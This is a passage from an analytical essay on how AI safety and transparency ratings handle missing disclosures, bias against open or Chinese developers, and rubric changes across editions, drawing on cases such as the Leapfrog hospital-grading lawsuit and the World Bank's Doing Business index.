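Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally and gave an A+ for a reply and an F for silence, a reply would add 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. That would lift xAI from an F to a D- and put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai. Google DeepMind and Meta, which did reply, would each have dropped a grade if they hadn't. All of these changes could happen without any company managing risk differently.

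Companies that don't answer the survey also leave reviewers with less evidence in other domains, but answering doesn't guarantee a better grade. Z.ai answered and got an F for governance, lower than the D- that Alibaba Cloud got without answering. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in the survey at first and that the higher response "shows that they care". But companies may be answering only because they care about their grades.

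The transparency index has the same difficulty, because companies that prepare their own reports for it score considerably higher than the rest. The three top scorers all wrote their own reports, and none of the bottom three did. Part of the reason may be that secretive companies don't write reports, but the effort put into reporting matters too. When Wan and colleagues' index first included company reports, in 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. A safety index that had counted the earlier gaps as bad practice could have been wrong.

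### What silence proves

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding information suggests the information is unfavorable. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know how good their products are when buyers don't.

Suppose five developers have safety practices that deserve 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. If none discloses anything, outsiders can only assume that each is average, at 50. The best developer therefore gains by proving that it deserves 90. The other four now average 40, so the developer at 70 gains by disclosing as well. The same reasoning then applies to the developers at 50 and 30. Only the worst stays silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it deserves 10. Economists call this unravelling.

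If the pressure to disclose worked perfectly, raters could safely give every silent developer an F. But that requires that developers can prove what they disclose, that outsiders know the developers have the information, and that disclosure has no downside. Suppose disclosing hurts a developer as much as losing 25 points. The developer at 90 still discloses, because the 65 it is left with is better than the 50 outsiders would credit it with if it stayed silent. The developer at 70 also discloses, because 45 is better than 40. The developer at 50 would be left with 25 if it disclosed, but outsiders will credit it with 30 if it stays silent like the two worst. An outsider who then assumes the worst about every silent developer will be wrong about two of the three.

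Disclosure has drawbacks for AI developers. It takes staff time, but that is probably the smallest drawback for companies that spend billions on computing. Legal exposure is more serious. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied, and if a company publishes an account of a risk it knew about, that account could become evidence against the company. Some secrecy also protects the public. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and the full results of a test on biological weapons might help someone trying to build one.

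Silence is therefore more suspicious on some questions than on others. Publishing a whistleblower policy doesn't help thieves, so a company that won't publish one has a weaker excuse than a company that won't describe its security. Silence is also more suspicious when similar companies have answered. xAI's failure to reply is harder to excuse than Mistral's, because xAI had replied before and its American competitors all replied.

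Even so, silence is usually weak evidence of poor practice. If 80% of careless developers and 50% of careful ones would ignore a survey, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careless should become about 62% confident when it doesn't respond. That is enough reason to investigate the developer, but hardly enough to give it an F.

Readers can also be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), players who knew a secret number tended to reveal it when it was high and hide it when it was low. Many of the players guessing the hidden numbers guessed too high.

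### Putting bounds on a score

A rater who lacks evidence about some of a company's practices can publish a range instead of a single score. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted indicators, and a company has documented only four of them, averaging 50% on those four. They contribute 20 percentage points to the overall score. The company's true score is therefore between 20%, if it deserves nothing on the other six, and 80%, if it deserves full marks on all of them. Any single figure depends on an assumption about the missing evidence.

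| Treatment of the six unknown indicators | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Give zero for each | 20% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Give the average mark of other companies, here 70% | 62% |
| Give full marks | 80% |

The range also shows which comparisons are safe. This company is certainly worse than one with a fully documented score of 85%, but it could be better or worse than one with 60%. A rater can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that companies never do better on what they hide than on what they publish. That would lower the top of the range to 50%, and readers could decide whether to accept the assumption.

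The same method gives a rough limit on how much missing evidence could lower a company's score in the Future of Life Institute's index. Suppose that xAI's F for governance comes entirely from missing evidence and that the company deserves an A+. Its overall score would rise by at most 0.72 (4.3/6) to 1.37, which is a D+. Under the same assumption, DeepSeek and Mistral would each get a D. Missing evidence about governance therefore can't explain why these three companies are so far behind Anthropic. But the possible effect grows quickly if evidence is missing in other areas too. If xAI also deserved an A+ for Existential Safety, it would score 2.08 and pass Google DeepMind.

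Outsiders can run safety tests on a released model without the company's cooperation, and the Current Harms domain relies partly on such tests. xAI and Mistral got an F in that domain and DeepSeek a D-, so poor disclosure alone is unlikely to explain their low grades, though some of the criteria may suit hosted products better than open models. Alibaba Cloud's results are more ambiguous. It got a C- for Current Harms, close to Google DeepMind's C, but an F for Risk Assessment. It may do little testing for dangerous capabilities, or it may do more than it publishes.

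### The hospitals that declined a survey

An American court recently had to decide whether a rater may give low marks for not disclosing information. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit, gives hospitals a safety grade from A to F twice a year, based on 22 measures from federal data and its own voluntary survey.

The trial judge's ruling, which accompanies the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), explains how Leapfrog scored hospitals that didn't answer its survey. Leapfrog at first gave hospitals with no recent score the average for similar hospitals on three measures: computerised prescribing, bar codes on medicines and hand hygiene. It came to think that this gave hospitals that didn't answer an undeserved benefit. From autumn 2024 it gave them the lowest score of any participating hospital on each measure, as it already did for intensive care staffing.

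The four marks came to 60 out of a possible 400. No participating hospital had received the lowest score on all four. These measures counted for 31% of the grade of a hospital that didn't answer the survey, compared with 24% for one that did, because Leapfrog dropped three other survey measures for nonrespondents and spread their weight over the rest.

Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their grades fell from Cs and Ds in spring 2024 to Ds and Fs that autumn. In April 2025 they sued under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

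Leapfrog's defence, that hospitals decline the survey to avoid revealing poor safety, resembled the unravelling argument. According to Stet News' *Tenet’s 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026), Leapfrog's lawyer pointed out that Tenet Healthcare, which owns the five hospitals, had not produced the missing data even during the lawsuit, and told the court this was "because it is not good."

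Judge Donald Middlebrooks rejected that inference in March 2026. He found that the work of completing the survey was enough to explain why a hospital might decline. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, had testified that it took two weeks of staff time. Leapfrog had also not analyzed whether hospitals that didn't answer performed worse on the measures. When the five hospitals last answered, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures, slightly above the 362 that participating hospitals averaged in 2025. The 2021 scores were old by the time of the trial, but they were much better evidence than the assigned 60.

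Much of the ruling concerned what Leapfrog told the public. On its website, Leapfrog said that the grades reflected how well hospitals did on safety, not whether they completed the survey. A marketing professor who testified for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach the note that Leapfrog had assigned a score because the hospital hadn't reported one. A member of Leapfrog's expert panel had called the new method a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" in an email. Middlebrooks found the practice unfair and deceptive. He ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' grades and forbade it to mark them down for missing data.

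Binder disputed much of this in Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*. She said that raters commonly fill in missing scores and that the expert panel had supported the change, though it never holds formal votes.

The trial didn't settle whether the assigned marks had lowered the hospitals' grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the four measures, spread their weight over the others and found that the grades stayed poor. The hospitals' expert gave them average marks on all seven missing survey measures and reached a different conclusion. The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. On a simple weighted average, raising the four measures from 60 to 370 out of 400 would add about 24 points out of 100 to the overall score.

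Middlebrooks didn't rule that the hospitals were safe, either. Stet News reported that the federal government's ratings gave one of the five hospitals two stars out of five and the rest one star. The Mayo Clinic's rankings put all five in the bottom fifth of the country. Both use data that hospitals must report to the government. Leapfrog's way of grading hospitals that didn't fill in its survey may therefore have been invalid even though these hospitals really were poor. The compulsory data are better evidence of their poor quality than their refusal to fill in the survey.

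Leapfrog complied with the order and also stopped grading other hospitals that didn't report data to it. In spring 2026 it left about 450 hospitals ungraded. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reported that only 2% of hospitals got a D and less than 1% got an F. In November, 447 were still ungraded, according to *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026).

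Leapfrog has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, which set 18 December 2026 as the deadline for the last written argument (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reported that large news organisations have backed Leapfrog because they fear the effect on free speech. Barak Richman, a law professor, said in *Leapfrog Group’s legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026) that the Florida law should protect a business's customers, not the business being evaluated. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that Florida's attorney general has separately sued Leapfrog and Binder.

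The penalty seemed to get hospitals to answer, with participation rising from 73% to 79% after the change. Now a hospital that does badly has a good reason not to answer, because it then gets no grade. AI raters have the same problem, since a rule that is fair to companies that don't answer can also reward them for not answering. Raters could give one grade for documented practice, with a range for what they don't know, and a separate grade for disclosure. Not answering would still lower a company's disclosure grade, but readers wouldn't mistake that for evidence of poor practice.

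The Future of Life Institute is more open about this than Leapfrog was. It lists answering the survey as an indicator and shows in its main results which companies replied. But it counts that indicator toward the overall grade, and it doesn't say how its reviewers treated missing evidence in the other domains.

### Credit for promises

A rater can make the opposite mistake by giving a company credit for promises it doesn't keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers pledged to be open about how they carried out their safety policies. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. xAI published one about six weeks later. A rubric that gave xAI full marks for signing the pledge would have overrated its openness that summer.

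But the missing card was poor evidence of whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't check because xAI hadn't published the results. A rater who assumed that xAI had done no tests might have been wrong, and one who believed Hendrycks still couldn't have judged how good the tests were.

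Wang and colleagues studied more systematically whether companies followed through on eight commitments they began making to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, so these figures don't show that companies broke nearly half of their promises. Security is the subject on which companies have the best reason to say little, but if a company offers no evidence at all, nobody can hold it to its security promises. It could have an outside firm inspect its defences, then publish the firm's conclusion without describing the defences.

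A company can also have a good policy and still behave badly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticising the company. The institute also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. A rubric could have given them credit for those pledges for years, although no company ever had to act on one.

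Raters could reduce this error by recording each promise, its due date and whether the company kept it. A new promise would earn a few marks, and the company would get the rest only after keeping it. This would work well for promises with visible results, such as publishing a model card with every release. To check promises about internal practices, someone would have to inspect the company.

### What an auditor could find out

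An auditor with access to a company's records could distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, which no reader of public documents can do. The auditor might pick several released models and ask for the test results that managers had when they approved each release. The records should also show who had the power to stop a release and whether anyone used it. For a whistleblowing policy, the auditor could check how many warnings staff had raised and what managers did about them.

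The auditor's findings could correct a grade. Suppose a company earns 30 points out of 100 from public evidence. The auditor finds unpublished practices worth another 20 points, but also finds that the company doesn't do things that had earned it 5, so its practice is worth 45 points. The rubric was too harsh overall, but 50 of the 70 points the company missed were for things it doesn't do.

Auditing even two or three developers with different grades would give raters some idea of how far to trust public evidence about the others. The auditors would have to be independent, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial, commercial and governance ties to outside evaluators. Auditors would also need to be told to do more than compare a company with its own policy, since that comparison can find broken promises but will pass a company that made very few and kept them.

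New laws have made missing disclosures more informative about some companies' practices. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require an outside audit. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to describe what they removed. Failing to publish a report may now break the law and lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

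Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office. Most of that material goes to the regulator rather than the public, so officials may know that a company's public grade is wrong while raters and their readers don't. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

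Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in December that the six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027. Of the four developers that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, only xAI belongs to a signatory, so the accord won't provide the missing evidence about Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

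## Do the criteria suit developers of different kinds?

An indicator can be fair to one kind of developer and unfair to another, even if graders have all the evidence they need. AI raters usually apply the same indicators to closed developers, which keep their leading model's weights private, and open developers, which let anyone download them. They also apply the same indicators to American companies, which have relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and Chinese companies, which follow national rules on many of the same subjects.

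Test designers call this fault differential item functioning. An exam question has it if boys and girls who know the subject equally well have different chances of answering correctly. An indicator has it if developers with equally good practice have different chances of meeting it because they belong to different groups:

P(meets the indicator | practice of quality q, open) ≠ P(meets the indicator | practice of quality q, closed)

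A gap between two groups' results doesn't prove that an indicator is unfair to one of them, because the other may have better practice. Suppose 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones meet an indicator, whether they are open or closed. If three-quarters of closed developers are careful but only a quarter of open ones are, 65% of closed developers and 35% of open ones will meet it. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many are careful. Equal results can also hide unfairness. Suppose instead that half of closed developers and all open developers are careful, and 50% of each group meet the indicator. It is then unfair to open developers, because 80% of careful closed developers meet it but only 50% of careful open ones do.

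The 2023 transparency index contains gaps of this kind. Five of the seven closed developers, but none of the three open ones, earned a point for disclosing a way of monitoring how people used their models. If those five points had been distributed at random among the ten developers, they would all have gone to closed ones about 8% of the time. All three open developers and no closed one earned the point for full outside access to the model, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That indicator rewards releasing the weights, so the second gap isn't evidence of unfairness.

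### The dispute over BLOOMZ

In October 2023, four researchers criticized the transparency index on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. They focused on BLOOMZ, an open language model from BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. It had scored 53 out of 100, one point behind the winner, Meta's Llama 2. The critics calculated that BLOOMZ deserved 85. The first version of their critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), gave the figure as 87.

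The critics argued that the index really measured "how well-documented a commercial product is". Machine learning researchers generally call a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation methods, but the critics counted only three points in the index for releasing weights and data. The index also gave points for writing about possible harms, which the critics compared to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

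They also counted more than ten questions that couldn't apply to a model released for research under a permissive licence. One asked how users could appeal against a penalty for breaking the usage policy. Another asked what share of applications fell in each market sector, which Hugging Face had no way of knowing because people run the model on their own machines. Other complaints were about plain mistakes. For instance, the critics said BLOOMZ lost a point for not disclosing who owned its computing hardware, although the paper on the model named the owner.

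The critics acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Two of the index's own researchers had also contributed to BigScience, the project that developed BLOOMZ, so both sides of the dispute had ties to it.

In messages that EleutherAI quotes, the index's researchers replied that a developer could earn points by disclosing that it did not store or sell user data. Bommasani and colleagues generally give the point to any developer that says it doesn't do something, so an open developer can be fully transparent by explaining how far it monitors use. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect developers to foresee and deny everything they might later be asked about.

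The index's researchers also pointed out that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. The critics answered that OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of the six. They admitted that they had at first overlooked the sixth, the point for full access.

The rule about denials makes most of the disputed questions applicable, because a reader learns something from the sentence "we do not monitor use". But the questions are still easier for some developers than for others. A company with paying customers has to write usage policies anyway, while a research project has little reason to publish a list of things it doesn't do. Bommasani and colleagues say that such statements were exceedingly rare, and acknowledge that companies with larger legal teams or more documentation staff are likely to do better. Two equally candid developers could therefore get different marks, which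 is differential item functioning.

Inapplicable questions probably had only a modest effect on BLOOMZ's score. If it failed ten of them, leaving them out would raise its score from 53% to 59% (53/90), and giving it all ten points would raise it to 63%. Most of the gap between 53% and 85% must come from other disagreements, such as documents that the graders missed or refused to count. Some of the questions the critics disliked didn't hurt BLOOMZ's rank, because no developer, open or closed, got the points for market sectors or for the number of people affected.

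Open developers averaged 51 in that index and closed developers averaged 31. The index could still be biased against open developers, as its critics claimed, because they said the real difference in transparency was large enough to outweigh the bias.

### What happened in later editions

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators but asked developers to submit their own evidence. StarCoder, another open model that Hugging Face helped to build, replaced BLOOMZ. StarCoder's developers came first with 85 points, including all 32 for the data, labour and computing behind the model. An open research project could therefore do very well on the disputed indicators if its own staff submitted the evidence. StarCoder is a different model with its own documentation, so its score doesn't show that BLOOMZ also deserved 85.

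Some differences between open and closed developers remained under the new process. The median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one, but closed developers did better on disclosing risks and safeguards. Open developers often lost points on safeguards because they didn't state that they had applied none. The same problem with denials arose in 2023.

The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. Stanford CRFM had planned from the start to revise them as the industry changed, so the critique may not have been the reason. Among open developers in the new edition, Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The other eight companies averaged about 35. A rubric that simply punished or rewarded openness wouldn't produce a 51-point gap among open developers. The type of customer may matter more, since the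 three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

### Does the safety index penalise open models?

Mistral raised a similar objection to the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source work such as its own. It said that businesses using its models can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires", and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

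The indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is the most likely to penalise open developers. A closed developer can offer fine-tuning on its own computers and keep its filters running, but someone who downloads an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released the weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

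Mistral's defence works for a business that wants a safe product, but it doesn't address attackers. Mistral also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Marks lost on this indicator therefore reflect a real difference in risk. That difference is larger for more capable models, because removing their safeguards gives an attacker much more, but the indicator's definition doesn't take capability into account. The institute would give credit for tamper-resistant safeguards, but its evidence sheets list no developer that has them, so nobody has shown that an open developer can meet this part of the standard.

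Several other indicators also work differently for open models.

| Indicator | What changes when a developer releases the weights | Does the change matter for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| User privacy | Customers can run the model without sending their data to the developer. | Yes, and the institute counts it in open developers' favour. |
| Watermarking | Users may be able to remove the part of the system that marks its output. | Yes, although a developer can still mark what its own services produce. |
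| Incident reporting | The developer sees little of what happens on other people's machines. | Partly. It can't report what it can't see, but it can invite reports and pass them on. |
| System prompts | Customers write their own standing instructions for the model. | Not for downloaded copies, but the indicator still suits a developer's own chatbot. |
| Outside testing before release | Nothing prevents it. | Yes. Testing matters more, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. |

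Openness explains little of Mistral's F. If the nine Current Harms indicators count equally, changing Mistral's fine-tuning mark from an F to an A+ would raise its overall score by 4.3/54, or about 0.08, to 0.41, which is still an F. The same change would leave DeepSeek with an F and Z.ai with a D-.

Z.ai, like Mistral, released its frontier weights, but it got a C- for Current Harms where Mistral got an F, partly because Z.ai's model refused far more harmful requests in the benchmarks. Mistral could keep its models open and still follow the institute's main advice, which is to publish a safety framework, explain who is in charge of safety, take extreme risks seriously and improve its benchmark results.

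Releasing weights is also a developer's choice, unlike a pupil's sex or first language. If a rubric measures the risk a company creates, that choice is part of the practice being graded. If it measures how diligently a company manages its chosen business model, raters should compare open developers with one another.

### Chinese companies and Chinese law

The three Chinese companies in the institute's index average 0.74, and the five with American owners average 1.78. This gap could reflect the companies' practices, the rubric or both.

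The institute tries to prevent unfairness by giving its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Reviewers might otherwise assume that a careful company publishes voluntary policies, as American companies tend to. The guide explains, for example, that a recommended Chinese standard on the security of generative AI carries no penalties of its own. Companies follow it anyway, because regulators refer to it when they judge compliance with binding rules. A reviewer who didn't know this could think that following the standard was optional in practice. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works at a university in Beijing and runs an AI safety institute there.

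The guide can correct a bias against Chinese companies, but they can also get marks for legal duties without anyone checking that they comply. On watermarking, the institute's evidence sheet gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud one shared "Yes", because a national standard requires labels on AI-generated content and the government enforces it. For Google DeepMind, the sheet describes the company's own watermark and the tool that detects it. The law is decent evidence if officials enforce it well, but a company that ignored it would get the same "Yes". The institute could check by generating text and images with each company's service and looking for the labels.

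Shared legal duties also do little to distinguish the three companies. If their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, as the institute says, their scores in the areas the law covers mostly measure the Chinese government's rules.

Chinese law has detailed rules on privacy and labelling, but according to the guide, no binding national rule explicitly deals with frontier AI risks or how to assess them. A draft Shanghai standard lists dangers such as help with biological weapons and self-replicating models, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. All three Chinese companies got an F for Risk Assessment. They can't dispute that grade by saying the law already requires them to test for frontier risks, although they may have run some tests without publishing them.

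The indicators on voluntary schemes are more open to objection. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern reporting to a G7 process and signing the European Union's code of practice. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, so a Chinese company may have less reason to take part than an equally careful American or European one. If the three companies now get nothing for these indicators, giving them full marks would raise each overall score by about 0.14, assuming all ten indicators are weighted equally. That would lift Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from a D- to a D and leave DeepSeek with an F. Full marks would be too generous because the code contains real safety commitments, but a rater could give credit for equivalent commitments made elsewhere.

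### How a rater could check

A rater could write down the purpose of each indicator and the different ways a developer might serve it. A whistleblowing policy, for instance, is meant to let staff report dangers without punishment, which a developer might achieve through a published policy or a legal channel that staff actually use. The rater would then regrade every developer with the alternatives allowed. If the marks rose mainly for one group of developers, the original wording was probably unfair to that group. If they hardly changed, the group's low marks would be harder to blame on the indicator.

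An experiment could test whether graders are influenced by a company's country or by whether its safety practices are required. The rater would write two descriptions of an imaginary developer, with the same tests and controls in both. One would describe an American company that adopts them voluntarily, and the other a Chinese company that adopts them under an enforced rule. Each grader would see one version, chosen at random. Since the practices are the same, any consistent difference in grades would come from the country, the rule, or both.

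Seven reviewers wouldn't be enough for this. In the invented figures used earlier for the institute's panel, a single reviewer's grade has a variance of 0.65 around a company's average. With that variance, the rater would need about 41 graders per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a grade point. It could recruit other experts, but their biases might differ from the panel's.

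The usual statistical test matches members of two groups who have similar overall scores and compares how often they meet each indicator. It needs many real developers, and nine companies are too few. Suppose all three open developers fail an indicator and two of the six closed ones fail it too. If the five failures had fallen at random, all three open developers would be among them 12% of the time, so even this large gap could easily be due to chance.

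The open and closed groups also differ by country. None of the three open developers is American, while five of the six closed ones have American owners. Only a comparison with the sixth, Alibaba Cloud, can separate the effect of openness from that of being outside the United States. The best available match for it is Z.ai, since both are Chinese and their overall scores differ by 0.01. But Z.ai answered the institute's survey and Alibaba Cloud didn't, so even this pair differs in more than openness.

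## When a score changes, has the developer changed or the rubric?

A developer's score can change because the developer changed its practices, or because the rater rewrote the rubric or collected different evidence. An industry average can also change because it includes different companies. The transparency index is a good case for separating these causes because its average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

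### Why the transparency average fell

In 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the index's 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Several became harder to meet. For example, in 2024 a developer earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically aimed for in the later stages of training, so a developer that republished its old document could lose the point. Other changes made the index easier. Companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, for example, instead of all of them.

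The set of companies changed as well. The researchers scored 14 companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine were in both editions. Leaving out the five that dropped out lowers the 2024 average from 57.9 to 55.3. The nine that stayed fell to 49.2 in 2025, and adding the four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, lowers the 2025 average to 40.7. About 11 points of the 17-point drop therefore came from the change of companies and aren't evidence that any company became less open.

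| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | -2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | -5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | -6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | -9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | -14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | -29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | -37 | Researchers |
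| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 | |

Wan and colleagues list together the score drops at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, which average 15.5 points. This average overstates the overall decline because it leaves out AI21 Labs' smaller drop and the gains at IBM and Writer.

Comparing the same nine companies removes the effect of who was in the index, but not the effects of the new indicators or the new way of collecting evidence. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, which tends to raise a score, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. The seven that wrote their own both times fell by only 1.9 points on average, but their individual changes ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 31. A harder rubric could lower everyone's score, but it doesn't easily explain why Meta and IBM, four points apart in 2024, were 64 points apart a year later. The evidence that some companies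 changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the industry as a whole became less open.

### Information that companies stopped giving

The clearest evidence that a developer has changed comes from questions it answered one year and not the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) it used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures and wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability programmes. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and then stopped naming one. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but in 2025 gave only the type and the total hours of use.

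These answers mostly concern different models. The companies said less about a new model than they had about an old one, which is a change in practice even if they deleted nothing. Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate backsliding, so the examples can't show how common it was.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. A change in scoring could not produce that drop, although a more demanding questionnaire might have put some companies off.

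### Linking two editions with anchor indicators

Exam boards that set new questions every year have the same problem, since a lower average could mean weaker pupils or harder questions. One solution is to repeat some questions. The equivalent in a rating is a set of anchor indicators, which the rater words identically and marks by the same standard in both editions. Using them to put the two editions' scores on one scale is called linking.

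Suppose a rater keeps 20 of its 100 indicators and replaces the other 80. The table shows how many indicators the average company meets in each edition.

| | First edition | Second edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor indicators | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | -5 percentage points |
| Other 80 indicators | 48 (60%) | 34 (42.5%) | Not comparable |
| Total score | 60 | 45 | -15 points |

Companies did five percentage points worse on the questions that stayed the same. If those questions are typical of the old rubric, the companies would have scored about 55 on it in the second year. Five points of the fall then come from the companies, and the other ten from harder questions:

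Change in the companies = change in the anchor percentage

Change in the rubric = change in the total score - change in the anchor percentage

The method fails if the anchors aren't typical. If all 20 were about documents that every company publishes, such as terms of use, their scores would stay the same even if companies had stopped disclosing everything else.

The 2025 transparency index allows only a rough link between the 2024 and 2025 scores. Wan and colleagues identify the nine unchanged indicators and give examples of how companies' answers changed, but they don't report a total score for those nine. Nine indicators for nine companies make 81 marks, so a net loss of just five would look like a fall of six percentage points. By marking the 2024 reports again under the 2025 rules, the researchers could get a better estimate for the indicators that became stricter, but not for subjects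 that nobody asked about in 2024.

### Chile's rank in Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made tasks such as starting a firm, registering property and paying taxes. Business Standard reported that Chile fell from 25th in 2006 to 49th in 2010 under Michelle Bachelet, a socialist president, and recovered to 34th by 2014 under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. After Bachelet returned to office, Chile dropped to 57th in 2017, according to BusinessLIVE (2018). In January 2018 Paul Romer, the bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile and said that changes in method had given the wrong impression of its business climate.

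Sandefur and Wadhwa (2018), in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, recalculated the ranks from 2006 to 2018 using the same method and countries throughout. Business Standard reported that Chile's recalculated rank moved only between 30th and 39th. Most of the swing in its official rank between governments had come from changes in the method. Chile was an extreme case, since the gaps between official and recalculated ranks were much smaller for most countries.

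In *Doing Business*, Romer did a similar calculation for 2013 to 2017. Chile fell 5 places with fixed indicators, compared with more than 20 in the published ranking. But different sets of fixed indicators can still give conflicting results when changes are small. Between 2016 and 2017, when the bank also kept its indicators the same, Chile's rank fell on Romer's set but rose on the bank's.

Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the bank, defended the index in *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (Center for Global Development, 2018). Devarajan said the bank had added indicators on the advice of outside experts and discouraged people from comparing ranks across a change of method. That is a fair defence of the new indicators, but politicians and journalists compared the ranks anyway.

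Romer withdrew the suggestion of political bias. In *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, Morck and Shou (2018) audited three editions' data for Chile and twelve other economies and found no manipulation. They thought each major change of method was justified, but found that together the changes moved many countries' scores "mechanically". They suggested putting new subjects into separate indicators and publishing a second ranking based only on parts that had never changed, such as the time and cost of getting a building permit. That ranking would have worked as a set of anchors.

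The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021, after an inquiry found irregularities in the data for other countries, including China. An index can therefore mislead people about change even when its staff are honest, and an audit that clears some editions doesn't guarantee that the rest are accurate.

### When a rater rewrites its old scores

A rater that changes its method can recalculate earlier scores to keep the whole series consistent, but this helps readers only if the rater discloses the recalculation and keeps the original scores. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared data from Refinitiv, a commercial ESG rater, downloaded in September 2018 with data for the same years downloaded in September 2020, and found widespread changes to past scores. *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (Liang, 2021), a commentary on an earlier version of the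 study, notes that 87% of the scores in the sample had gone down and that Refinitiv often hadn't announced the changes. A company spokesperson rejected the allegation, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*.

*Is History Repeating Itself?* found that companies with higher ESG scores did better on the stock market in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. An investor who saw only the rewritten scores might think they had predicted returns, although nobody had those scores at the time. Similarly, an AI rater that lowered a developer's old grades after an accident would make its index look better at predicting accidents than it was. The Future of Life Institute and Stanford CRFM avoid this by keeping their earlier editions online.

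### Is a higher score a real improvement?

Once a rubric is published, developers can see exactly what will earn marks. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

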